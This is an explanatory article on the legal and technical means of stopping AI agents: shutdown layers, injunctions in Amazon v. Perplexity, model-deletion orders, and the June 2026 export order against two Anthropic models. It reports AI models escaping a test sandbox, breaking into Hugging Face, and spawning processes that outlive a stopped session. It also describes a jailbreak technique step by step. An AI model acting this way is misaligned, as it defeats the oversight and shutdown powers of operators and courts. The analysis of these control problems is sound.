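# Who can override an AI system: court orders, government shutdown powers and the problem of enforcing them

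## What does it mean to override an AI system, and who could do it?

Overriding an AI system means stopping, slowing, restricting or redirecting what it is currently doing. Courts and governments have begun to care about this because companies now give work to AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools and accounts with little step-by-step human direction. An agent can email a supplier and may also pay them, where a chatbot would only draft the email. A judge or minister who wants to stop an agent can use a good deal of existing law, but that law applies to people and companies, so whether the software stops depends on what they can do to it.

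An override needs three things at once: legal authority to order it, an addressee (the person or organisation that the order legally commands), and the technical means to carry it out. Suppose a retailer runs an agent on a rented cloud account to collect competitors' prices and reorder stock. One competitor sues over the collecting, and at noon a judge orders the retailer to stop the agent. A manager closes the agent's session within minutes. At three o'clock requests from the retailer's account are still reaching the competitor's website, because the agent had earlier started a second program to do the collecting, and the only employee who can log in to the cloud account is on a flight. The judge had legal authority, the order had an addressee, and nobody defied the court, but the retailer had no technical means of doing what the order required.

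Attempts to override an AI system can fail at different points. In September 2026 an internal research model at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got around the internet restrictions of its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The company's authority was not in doubt, since it owned everything involved, but it lacked a working automatic stop and, by its own account, clarity about whether the run should have ended.

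In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face shut them out without knowing who had sent them. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), OpenAI took another four days to work out that the agents were its own. Until then, a court would have had nobody to serve with an order.

A system can also go unstopped because nobody has clear authority to stop it. Perez, a law professor, used two language models from rival laboratories to code about 1,400 reports of AI harm from a public incident database. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the reason varied with the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody could usually have intervened, but nobody had clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots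 and agents, the capacity to stop the system was mostly missing. The proportions are rough because language models did the coding and the database holds only reported incidents, but the split is plausible and matches the cases above.

A court may want to stop an AI agent whether or not it has rebelled against its operator. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, reserves the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. An agent that an attacker has hijacked falls outside that definition, as does one that faithfully carries out an unlawful instruction.

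### What there is to stop

An agent has two main parts. The model produces text, including requests to use tools. A surrounding program, often called a harness, connects the model to files, accounts and other software and carries out those requests. When a model "sends" an email, it only writes a request, and the program that holds the mail account sends the message. Perez therefore argues that text in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until the program acts on it, and that the program is ordinary software that ordinary measures will stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* makes the same point from the buyer's perspective, warning that an instruction to stop does little while the agent can still use its tools.

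People can intervene in an AI system at several levels, from a single run to the power supply. The table regroups the six sites that Perez lists and adds the stored weights, the files of numbers that training produces and that make up the model.

| Layer | What stopping it does | What it leaves running | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's session | Ends the run in progress | Work the agent has delegated, scheduled or launched | User or deploying company |
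| An account or its credentials (passwords and digital keys) | Shuts the agent out of one service | The program, which may retry or go through another tool or account | Deploying company or the service's operator |
| The deployed model | Ends new output, for one job or for every customer | The program, with requests already sent | Developer, or whoever else serves the model |
| The stored weights | Prevents a fresh start from that copy | Models already loaded into memory, and copies elsewhere | Whoever holds the copy |
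| The machines | Ends everything on them, including unrelated work | Whatever runs on other machines; the program can start again there | Host, or a company that owns its hardware |
| Power and network supply | A power cut halts the equipment; a network cut isolates it | After a power cut, work elsewhere; after a network cut, local computation too | Utility, data centre or network operator |

The session is the easiest layer to reach and the least reliable. Work that the agent has handed on may continue after the session is stopped, and stopping the agent can also trigger new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a task that waits for a regular signal from the agent and starts when the signal stops. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If a service must keep running, a trusted replacement also has to take over before the stop. Good records of what the agent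 started are therefore as important as the means to stop it. With incomplete records, the operator must either miss some of the work or interrupt unrelated tasks.

An override at the model layer does not need the agent's cooperation. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of this kind, which the company announced after the September failure. Each research job registers and receives an identifier. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks that the identifier is still authorised, and refuses the request if someone has withdrawn authorisation. OpenAI says the model could keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the instruction to stop, because the system stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. The surrounding research process may continue, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes,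 but it gets nothing further from the model through that route. OpenAI has published no independent test of the 35-second figure. The figure also excludes the time people take to decide, which was much of the problem in September.

Weights raise a different difficulty because they are files that anyone with access can copy quickly. Deleting one copy does not affect a second copy in another country, and an outsider cannot easily confirm that even the first was deleted. Similarly, a company that switches off its own AI service does not stop other people from running the same model elsewhere.

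Stopping an AI system lower down the stack is more certain to work at the point where the stop is applied, but it does more collateral damage. The program and the model usually sit on servers belonging to different firms, so shutting down one firm's machines leaves the other half intact. A power cut may also corrupt the logs that investigators would need. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models.

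No list of layers is complete. In the July incident, the agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify, and Perez concedes that his six sites do not include such a channel. Stopping the agent at any layer also does not reverse what it has already done. If it has sent a payment instruction to a bank, someone must still find out whether the payment is pending or complete and whether the bank can recall it.

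### Who can do what today

Often the user can only close a session and withdraw permissions they granted, such as access to a mailbox. Sometimes the person present can do even less. Perez imagines an agent overheating a connected oven while the only person at home is a child with no account. If an agent shuts down on request, anyone whose request it accepts can stop it, even without authority over it. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

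The deploying company, the business that puts the agent to work, has the widest choice of ordinary tools. It can give each agent its own identity on a cloud service and revoke that identity's access, as a security executive recommends in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. It can also buy a product such as the one from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which halts a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account and blocks the agent's credentials, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports. The security firm CrowdStrike says that its own version ends an agent where it runs, prevents a relaunch and cuts its access to the company network. Both descriptions are vendors' claims. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga raises a fair objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that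 the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. A deploying company that rents its model from a developer also cannot control the model itself unless its contract allows it to.

A developer can stop models running on its own machines, for one customer or for all. It can also set itself rules for doing so, as OpenAI does by expecting its teams to pause flagged activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A developer cannot end a program on a customer's server or recall weights it has released for download.

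A host, which supplies the machines a system runs on, can suspend an account, shut down servers or disconnect them. It can see a customer's machines and traffic but may not know which process is the agent, so it will probably stop other processes too. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, from the British industry group NEPIC, points out that hosts matter because third-party data centres run nearly all current AI systems. A system on a company's own premises or on a local device is harder to reach, because a remote shutdown command works only if it can access the system and the owner has not disabled the command.

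Courts, regulators and ministers hold none of these controls. Police with a warrant can seize a machine they can find, but to do anything else, the state needs someone with a login to act. According to the broadcaster DW, politicians who speak of a government kill switch mean the authority to order a private company to disable or throttle its own systems. The order's effect then depends on what the company can technically do. In June 2026, for example, the US government told Anthropic, another leading developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

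The people with the most authority currently have the least direct control. Which of them should have the final say is a separate and contested question.

### Why an order goes to a person

No major jurisdiction treats an AI system as a legal person. Unlike a company, an AI system cannot legally own an account, appear as a defendant, receive an order or pay a fine, so a court that wants it stopped must order whoever owns or operates it to act. In US federal courts, under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds only the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and others acting in concert with them, provided they have notice of it. "Agents" in that rule means people and firms that act for a party, not software agents that the party uses.

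The arrangement assumes that machines do not evade orders on their own, although the law has long dealt with people who do. Perez illustrates this assumption with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars cheated emissions tests. Managers and engineers had planned the cheating, and the threat of punishment could influence them. Fines and imprisonment give people reasons to comply, but they can affect software only through what its owner does next.

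Orders come in two main forms. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, enforced by penalties for contempt. Somebody normally has to bring a case to get one. An administrative order is a binding command that a government body issues without a prior court judgment. The recipient must obey it first and can usually ask a court to review it afterwards. American safety law uses both. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft type by its own emergency order. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a district court to do it. The difference matters for AI mainly because an administrative order can take effect sooner.

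A voluntary shutdown by the developer involves neither a court order nor a government shutdown power. After its September incident, OpenAI paused some training, evaluation and other work with its most capable models, and it could resume when it chose, without approval from a judge or official. Government requests are harder to classify. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed a model under protest at the US government's request, although Perez finds that the request rested only on voluntary agreements.

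When several firms share one agent, it is hard to decide which of them an order should address. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the system's legal "provider". The firm that trained the model and still runs it is then no longer that system's provider, so the duty to act can pass to the company less able to stop the system.

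How much an addressee can do also depends on how independently the system works. A semi-autonomous system does defined parts of a task alone and returns to a person for approval or when something unexpected happens, so its operator can often stop it by withholding the next approval. More autonomous systems run continuously, with a human override as the only check. A system that controls its own platform has enough control over its accounts, hosting or control plane (the software that starts, stops and configures machines and services) to block or undo an attempt to stop it. This control comes in degrees. In the most extreme case, a court may have full authority and the addressee may be willing to comply, but the system has locked the addressee out by changing the password.

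## What can a court order when an AI agent does harm?

A court can order someone to pay for harm an AI agent has already done, but to stop the agent, it must issue an injunction. US federal courts apply the same injunction rules to an AI agent as to a polluting factory, so the plaintiff must persuade a judge that the case is strong and the harm serious.

### From the first request to contempt

The fastest remedy is a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are for a short time. Under Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue one before the defendant has heard of the case, if sworn facts show that irreparable harm would occur before the defendant could respond. Such an order lasts at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good cause or the defendant agrees to a longer period. The parties usually then argue over a longer order, called a preliminary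 injunction. In *Google LLC v. Point Financial, Inc*, a trade secrets dispute in the Northern District of California, the judge restrained the defendant and, in the same document, ordered it to show why the court should not issue a preliminary injunction.

A preliminary injunction normally lasts until the court has decided the case. Judge Milan Smith, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), restated the four things a plaintiff has to show:

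1. It is likely to win the case.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, meaning harm that a later payment would not repair.
3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours it.
4. The injunction is in the public interest.

In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, a plaintiff who can't show a likely win may still get a preliminary injunction by raising "serious questions" about the law or facts. The balance of hardships must tip sharply in the plaintiff's favour, and the other two conditions still apply. This sliding scale could help people harmed by AI agents, since courts have decided so few cases about agents that a likely win is hard to show. The process can still be slow. In the Northern District of California's *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc.* (2026), a trademark suit against OpenAI and others, the preliminary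 injunction came ten months after the temporary restraining order.

Under Rule 65(d)(1), the judge must state the terms of an injunction specifically and describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail. An order to "prevent the agent from causing further harm" would probably fail because the company could not tell what it had to do. A judge who orders particular changes to the code may not know whether they will work, and the next software update could make them pointless. It is usually more sensible to specify the result and let the defendant choose the method.

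A defendant who disobeys risks being held in contempt. In civil contempt, the judge tries to force compliance or compensate the plaintiff, for instance by fining the defendant for each day of disobedience or jailing a person until they comply. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court held in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949) that good intentions are no defence to civil contempt, so a company can't excuse itself merely by showing that nobody meant its agent to do what the order forbade.

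Being unable to comply is a better defence. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant can answer a charge of civil contempt by showing that compliance is currently impossible, but must produce the evidence. A company whose agent has locked it out of its own cloud account could try this defence. Courts often reject it when defendants caused their own inability to comply, and a plaintiff would surely argue that the company did so by running an agent without a working off switch. How a judge would rule is hard to predict.

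### Is an AI agent an "agent"?

Rule 65(d)(2) does not include software among the "agents" it binds, which is consistent with how American law defines agency. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law, describes agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's shopping agent under the federal hacking statute, where Smith called it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

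Software mostly doesn't need to be added to the list of those bound by a court order. If a judge forbids a company to enter a competitor's website, the company breaks the order by using a program to enter it, just as it would by having an employee do so.

It is harder to decide whose act it was when several people influence what the program does. For example, a user may choose the task while a developer's servers determine each step. In *Ryanair v. Booking*, a case about collecting data from an airline's website, Booking asked the court to dismiss the claim because somebody else had collected the data. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* recounts that the court refused, holding that a party who directs, induces or controls another's unlawful access may be liable for it. It is therefore more useful to argue about who controlled the act than about who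 carried it out. Control was also the central issue in the first big case about an AI agent, and two courts reached opposite conclusions on it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a web browser called Comet in July 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on a website for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

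Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that it did not want such agents in its store. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example through the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a visitor's browser to a website. According to Amazon, Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so the Assistant looked like a human customer. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) said it had raised the problem in August and then installed a security measure against Comet. According to Amazon's account in GeekWire's *Judge blocks Perplexity's AI bot from shopping on Amazon*, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around the measure. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the string to avoid the block.

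Amazon sent the letter on 31 October 2025, then sued and asked for a preliminary injunction on 4 November. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal statute against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. Under the federal statute, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation and obtained information, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

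Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026, 125 days after the complaint, although she had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social-media contacts in one place and, with its users' permission, caused promotional messages to be sent within Facebook. The Ninth Circuit held the company liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop, because the users' consent could not override Facebook's refusal. Chesney likewise reasoned that a customer's permission did not authorize Comet to access Amazon accounts once Amazon had objected. She found irreparable harm mainly because Perplexity had made clear that it would continue. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy found the outcome unsurprising but thought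 the order applied the hacking statute to agents very poorly.

PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) sets out the terms. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems, and from creating or using Amazon accounts to give its agents access. It covered any program deployed through Comet that could act autonomously or semi-autonomously on other companies' websites for a user. Perplexity also had to destroy the customer data its agents had collected, including copies held by web hosts and other suppliers, tell its staff about the order, and declare within 30 days that it had complied. Comet could still access the rest of the web. Perplexity had asked that Amazon post a $1 billion bond as security in case the injunction turned out to be wrong, but Chesney required none.

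Those terms did not specify how Perplexity had to keep the Assistant out. It could have blocked Amazon's account pages inside the browser, or made the Assistant identify itself so that Amazon could refuse it. The simplest method was probably to stop its servers from sending instructions for those pages. The Assistant cannot work without the servers, so this would have affected every copy of Comet at once, without users having to install anything. Perplexity therefore had the technical means to comply. If the Assistant had run entirely on users' computers, the order would still have bound Perplexity, but copies already in use might have continued to access the pages until their owners updated them.

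Checking compliance would have been harder, because the order relied on Perplexity's own declaration and Amazon's main complaint was that it couldn't distinguish the Assistant from a person using Chrome.

The injunction never took effect. Chesney suspended it for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Ninth Circuit paused it on 16 March, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported, and later extended the pause for the length of the appeal. On 4 August a three-judge panel set the injunction aside.

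The panel first asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, and did not decide whether a website's refusal outweighs a user's consent, the issue in *Power Ventures*. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation, so the Assistant could not break it. The browser on the user's computer requested Amazon's pages. Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with that computer but never contacted Amazon's servers directly. Smith concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. He thought *Power Ventures* gave little guidance because the judges in that case had assumed access.

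He was also cautious because the hacking statute is mainly a criminal law, and courts resolve ambiguities in such laws in the defendant's favour. He added that, on Amazon's reading, ordinary customers might also have been guilty of helping Perplexity to commit a crime. The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's.

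The ruling rests on a rather thin technical distinction. If one person dictates every step over the telephone while another types, the one dictating has a good deal of control, and Perplexity's servers did something similar. Smith declined to say whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to gain entry itself. He also limited the ruling to "access" under the two hacking laws, leaving other claims such as negligence open. Much of his reasoning would not apply to a version whose requests to Amazon came from Perplexity's own servers. The case is therefore a weak precedent for agents in general, even though it was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can lawfully access websites, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

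Under this ruling, if the user performs the act, the user is also the natural person to order to stop. IAPP argues that pursuing users may be legally sounder, because a principal answers for what an agent does on their behalf. It notes that Amazon first suspended customers' accounts, then changed its mind. But Amazon would need many orders against its own customers to achieve what one order against Perplexity was meant to do.

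Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Amazon was now relying on contract law. The Ninth Circuit had said its ruling left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

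Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, without seeking a court order. A website's owner can block an agent within hours, but it has to recognise the agent first, and Amazon says Muse does not identify itself either.

*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December she had trimmed the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Thirteen months after suing, Amazon has won one injunction, which never took effect.

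Perplexity was an easy defendant in most respects because it had a known address, appeared in court and could stop the Assistant through its servers. Amazon's difficulty was legal. A more urgent case might justify a temporary restraining order, but the plaintiff would still have to persuade a judge that the company, not its users, was acting unlawfully.

### Orders to delete data and models

A judge can also order a company to destroy what it obtained unlawfully, as Chesney did with Amazon's customer data. But if the company has already used the data to train a model, it may keep most of the benefit even after deleting them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has therefore required companies to delete models too.

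The best-known case concerned Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photos. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had used millions of faces from users' photos to develop its recognition technology, which it also sold to businesses. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete the retained photos, the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. It had 90 days to delete the models and then had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury.

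Everalbum agreed to this administrative order, so no judge tested it. But in 2022 a federal court in California approved a settlement with the same remedy, requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had unlawfully collected from children.

Deletion removes an unlawful advantage, and the prospect of losing an expensive model may discourage companies from misusing data. But it is a poor way to stop an agent that is doing harm now, because ninety days is far too long to wait and a sworn statement doesn't prove that the model was deleted. Deletion can also be disproportionate. Everalbum's models depended heavily on its users' photos, whereas a large language model draws on a vast number of sources. A judge would probably hesitate to destroy the whole model because a small part of its training data was unlawful, especially if many other businesses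 relied on it.

### Could the software obey the law itself?

All these orders rely on a person or company to act on the software. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, 2025) proposes building agents that refuse to act illegally. The paper argues that governments and criminal gangs depend on people who may refuse unlawful instructions, out of conscience or fear of prison. Agents loyal only to their principals, which the paper calls "AI henchmen", would remove that check.

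O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should serve their principals only within the law, above all in high-stakes settings such as government. They think current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so programmers would not have to translate each law into code, as earlier writers had assumed they would. They would have the law place duties directly on AI agents without granting them rights, so an agent could have legal obligations without being a legal person. This approach could easily be extended to agents that treat valid court orders as binding on themselves.

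Suppose that Perplexity, in Amazon's case, had built the Assistant to obey the hacking statute. Read literally, the statute does not apply to software, so the Assistant would have had nothing to obey. Imposing duties directly on AI agents would fill that gap. Perplexity could instead have had the Assistant check whether a human would break the law by doing the same thing. But the Assistant would then have had to decide whether a human helper may enter a customer's account with the customer's permission but against Amazon's wishes, which is close to the question the judges struggled with. Chesney and the appeals panel disagreed about the statute within five months, and an agent could hardly have known in March who would prevail.

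Ordering the agent directly is no simpler. The injunction of 9 March was genuine, but it was suspended from the start and later set aside. An agent that obeyed any authentic order would have stopped shopping when it had no duty to. It would need a reliable way to check whether an order applied to it and whether a higher court had intervened. Without reliable checks, anyone who could forge an order could stop the agent, much as the stranger using someone else's display name did in the case Perez recounts.

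O'Keefe and colleagues could fairly reply that they are mainly concerned with clear and serious illegality, such as breaches of core criminal and constitutional law, and not with a commercial dispute about web browsers. In those cases the idea is attractive. Suppose a court orders a government department to stop using agents to spy on its critics, and the minister has the technical means to stop them but ignores the order. Contempt proceedings could take months, but the spying would end at once if the agents refused to do it.

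The proposal to design agents that follow the law is much weaker when the agent has been hijacked or badly trained. An attacker who can make an agent ignore its developer's instructions can probably make it ignore a judge's too, and training that failed to keep an agent within its limits may also have failed to make it obey the law. Law-following design is still a useful extra safeguard, but a court that wants to be sure of stopping an agent also needs someone who can shut it down from outside.

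### A company with no human members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that a program could in effect run its own company. His article *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) uses the limited liability company, a common American business form whose owners are its "members". One person sets up the company as its only member, adopts an operating agreement (the company's internal contract) that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and then resigns. The company now has no members, but if it remains a legal person, the program can use it to hold property and make contracts.

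The resignation is the weak point. Under the model statute that many states have followed, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern contends that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes in a way their drafters never intended. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted that such companies are possible. They alarmed him because punishment would not deter the program as it deters people, and because states that compete for company registrations have little incentive to close the loophole.

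Scherer is probably right about what a court would do, because judges seldom welcome a reading of a statute that leaves nobody responsible. But the problem would remain even if courts agreed with Scherer, because people can get much the same result without a clever reading of any statute. A person could stay on as a member in name only, let the program make every decision and never look at the company's post.

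Either company would still be easier to sue than a program on its own, because it has a name and generally needs a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for it. A judge could issue an injunction against the company and fine it for contempt. If it had no officers, the judge would have nobody to jail, and fines would change the company's behavior only if the program took them into account.

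The court would then turn to the people and firms the company depended on. It could freeze the company's bank account and appoint a receiver, a person who takes charge of a company's property under the court's supervision. In many states the authorities could also ask a court to dissolve the company. Dissolution would end the company's legal existence, but the program might keep running for as long as someone supplied it with a machine.

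Wyoming's 2021 law on decentralised autonomous organisations, which are companies that run partly or wholly through shared software, addresses part of this difficulty. It allows an algorithm to manage such a company only if the underlying software can be updated or modified. A receiver would still need whatever credentials the change required. Bank staff will hand over control of an account when they see the court's order, but getting into the cloud account takes the password or a host willing and able to reset it.

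## What can governments already order, and what did the shutdown of June 2026 show?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department got two of the world's most capable AI models switched off in one evening, whereas Amazon waited four months for its injunction against Perplexity. The department used an administrative order under export-control law, which restricts the supply of militarily useful goods and know-how to foreigners. It is still unclear whether that law covers the use of an AI model at all.

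### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

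Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable's safeguards, known in the industry as a "jailbreak". According to the think tank CEPA, they took open-source code with known weaknesses, added some deliberately flawed code, and asked Fable to review it for security problems. Fable refused, but when they asked it to fix the code instead, it identified a number of the flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

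The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. CEPA reports that, according to Anthropic, officials gave the company a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details and never genuinely asked for its cooperation.

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The restriction covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

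Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A website can often detect which country a visitor is connecting from, but it can't easily distinguish a Canadian student in Boston from an American one. The company therefore disabled both models for every customer that night and left its other models running.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign staff, and let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction.

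On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, and says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 went back to the approved American organisations, while talks continued about its other users.

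### What the order was

The order was a letter. A US official confirmed this to Bloomberg, Freifeld of Reuters had seen a copy by 15 June, and Bloomberg published the text the next day. Some commentators took the order to be oral, including the export lawyer Loveless, who refers to a "verbal directive" in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The mistake probably comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), in which the company complained that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

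Lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, uses it to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment that usually precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter is not formally a ban, because the company can apply for the licence. But Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, and it would have been impractical to apply for a licence for each foreign user.

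The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

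The government's evidence is much less clear than its legal grounds. Freifeld reports that Lutnick warned of such a risk, while the News Times article says he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both descriptions fit a letter stating the risk the regulation requires without the facts behind it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the danger of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026), but he did not say what that evaluation had found.

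### Can using a model count as an export?

Export controls cover physical goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Under the deemed-export rule, if a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats the company as exporting it to that person's home country. This rule is how an order about exports could apply to a foreign employee in San Francisco.

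*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that government control of an AI model could mean control of its weights, its answers, or any use of the running model.

The law fits model weights best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly have denied access to Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the problem.

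Some answers might also qualify as controlled technology. If a model tells a foreign user how to build a tool that export law restricts, that answer arguably contains the "information necessary" to develop it. This reasoning could support controls on particular answers, but it does not easily support a ban on the whole model, because most of its answers concern other things. A ban would be easier to justify if the filters meant to block dangerous answers didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

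Lutnick's letter went furthest in treating any foreign use of the models as an export, and the legal argument is weakest on this point. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners, including Britons and Canadians, a reach that Mayer Brown describes as unprecedented.

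The government can reasonably reply that remote use may give away some of the underlying technology, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, answers that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation therefore shouldn't make remote use a deemed export. The comparison is good but may not be decisive, because distillation could turn out to be much more practical than reconstructing source code, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it.

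It is unclear whether a different statute would have worked better. The Treasury can use sanctions law to restrict some cloud services and has done so for Russia. But the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, it is an even weaker basis than export control.

On 15 June, the day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" but doubted that it covered remote use. Just Security's early analysis assumed that Commerce had relied on its power over weapons of mass destruction. The letter's text weakened the government's position because it showed that a worldwide restriction rested on a rule about a short list of countries.

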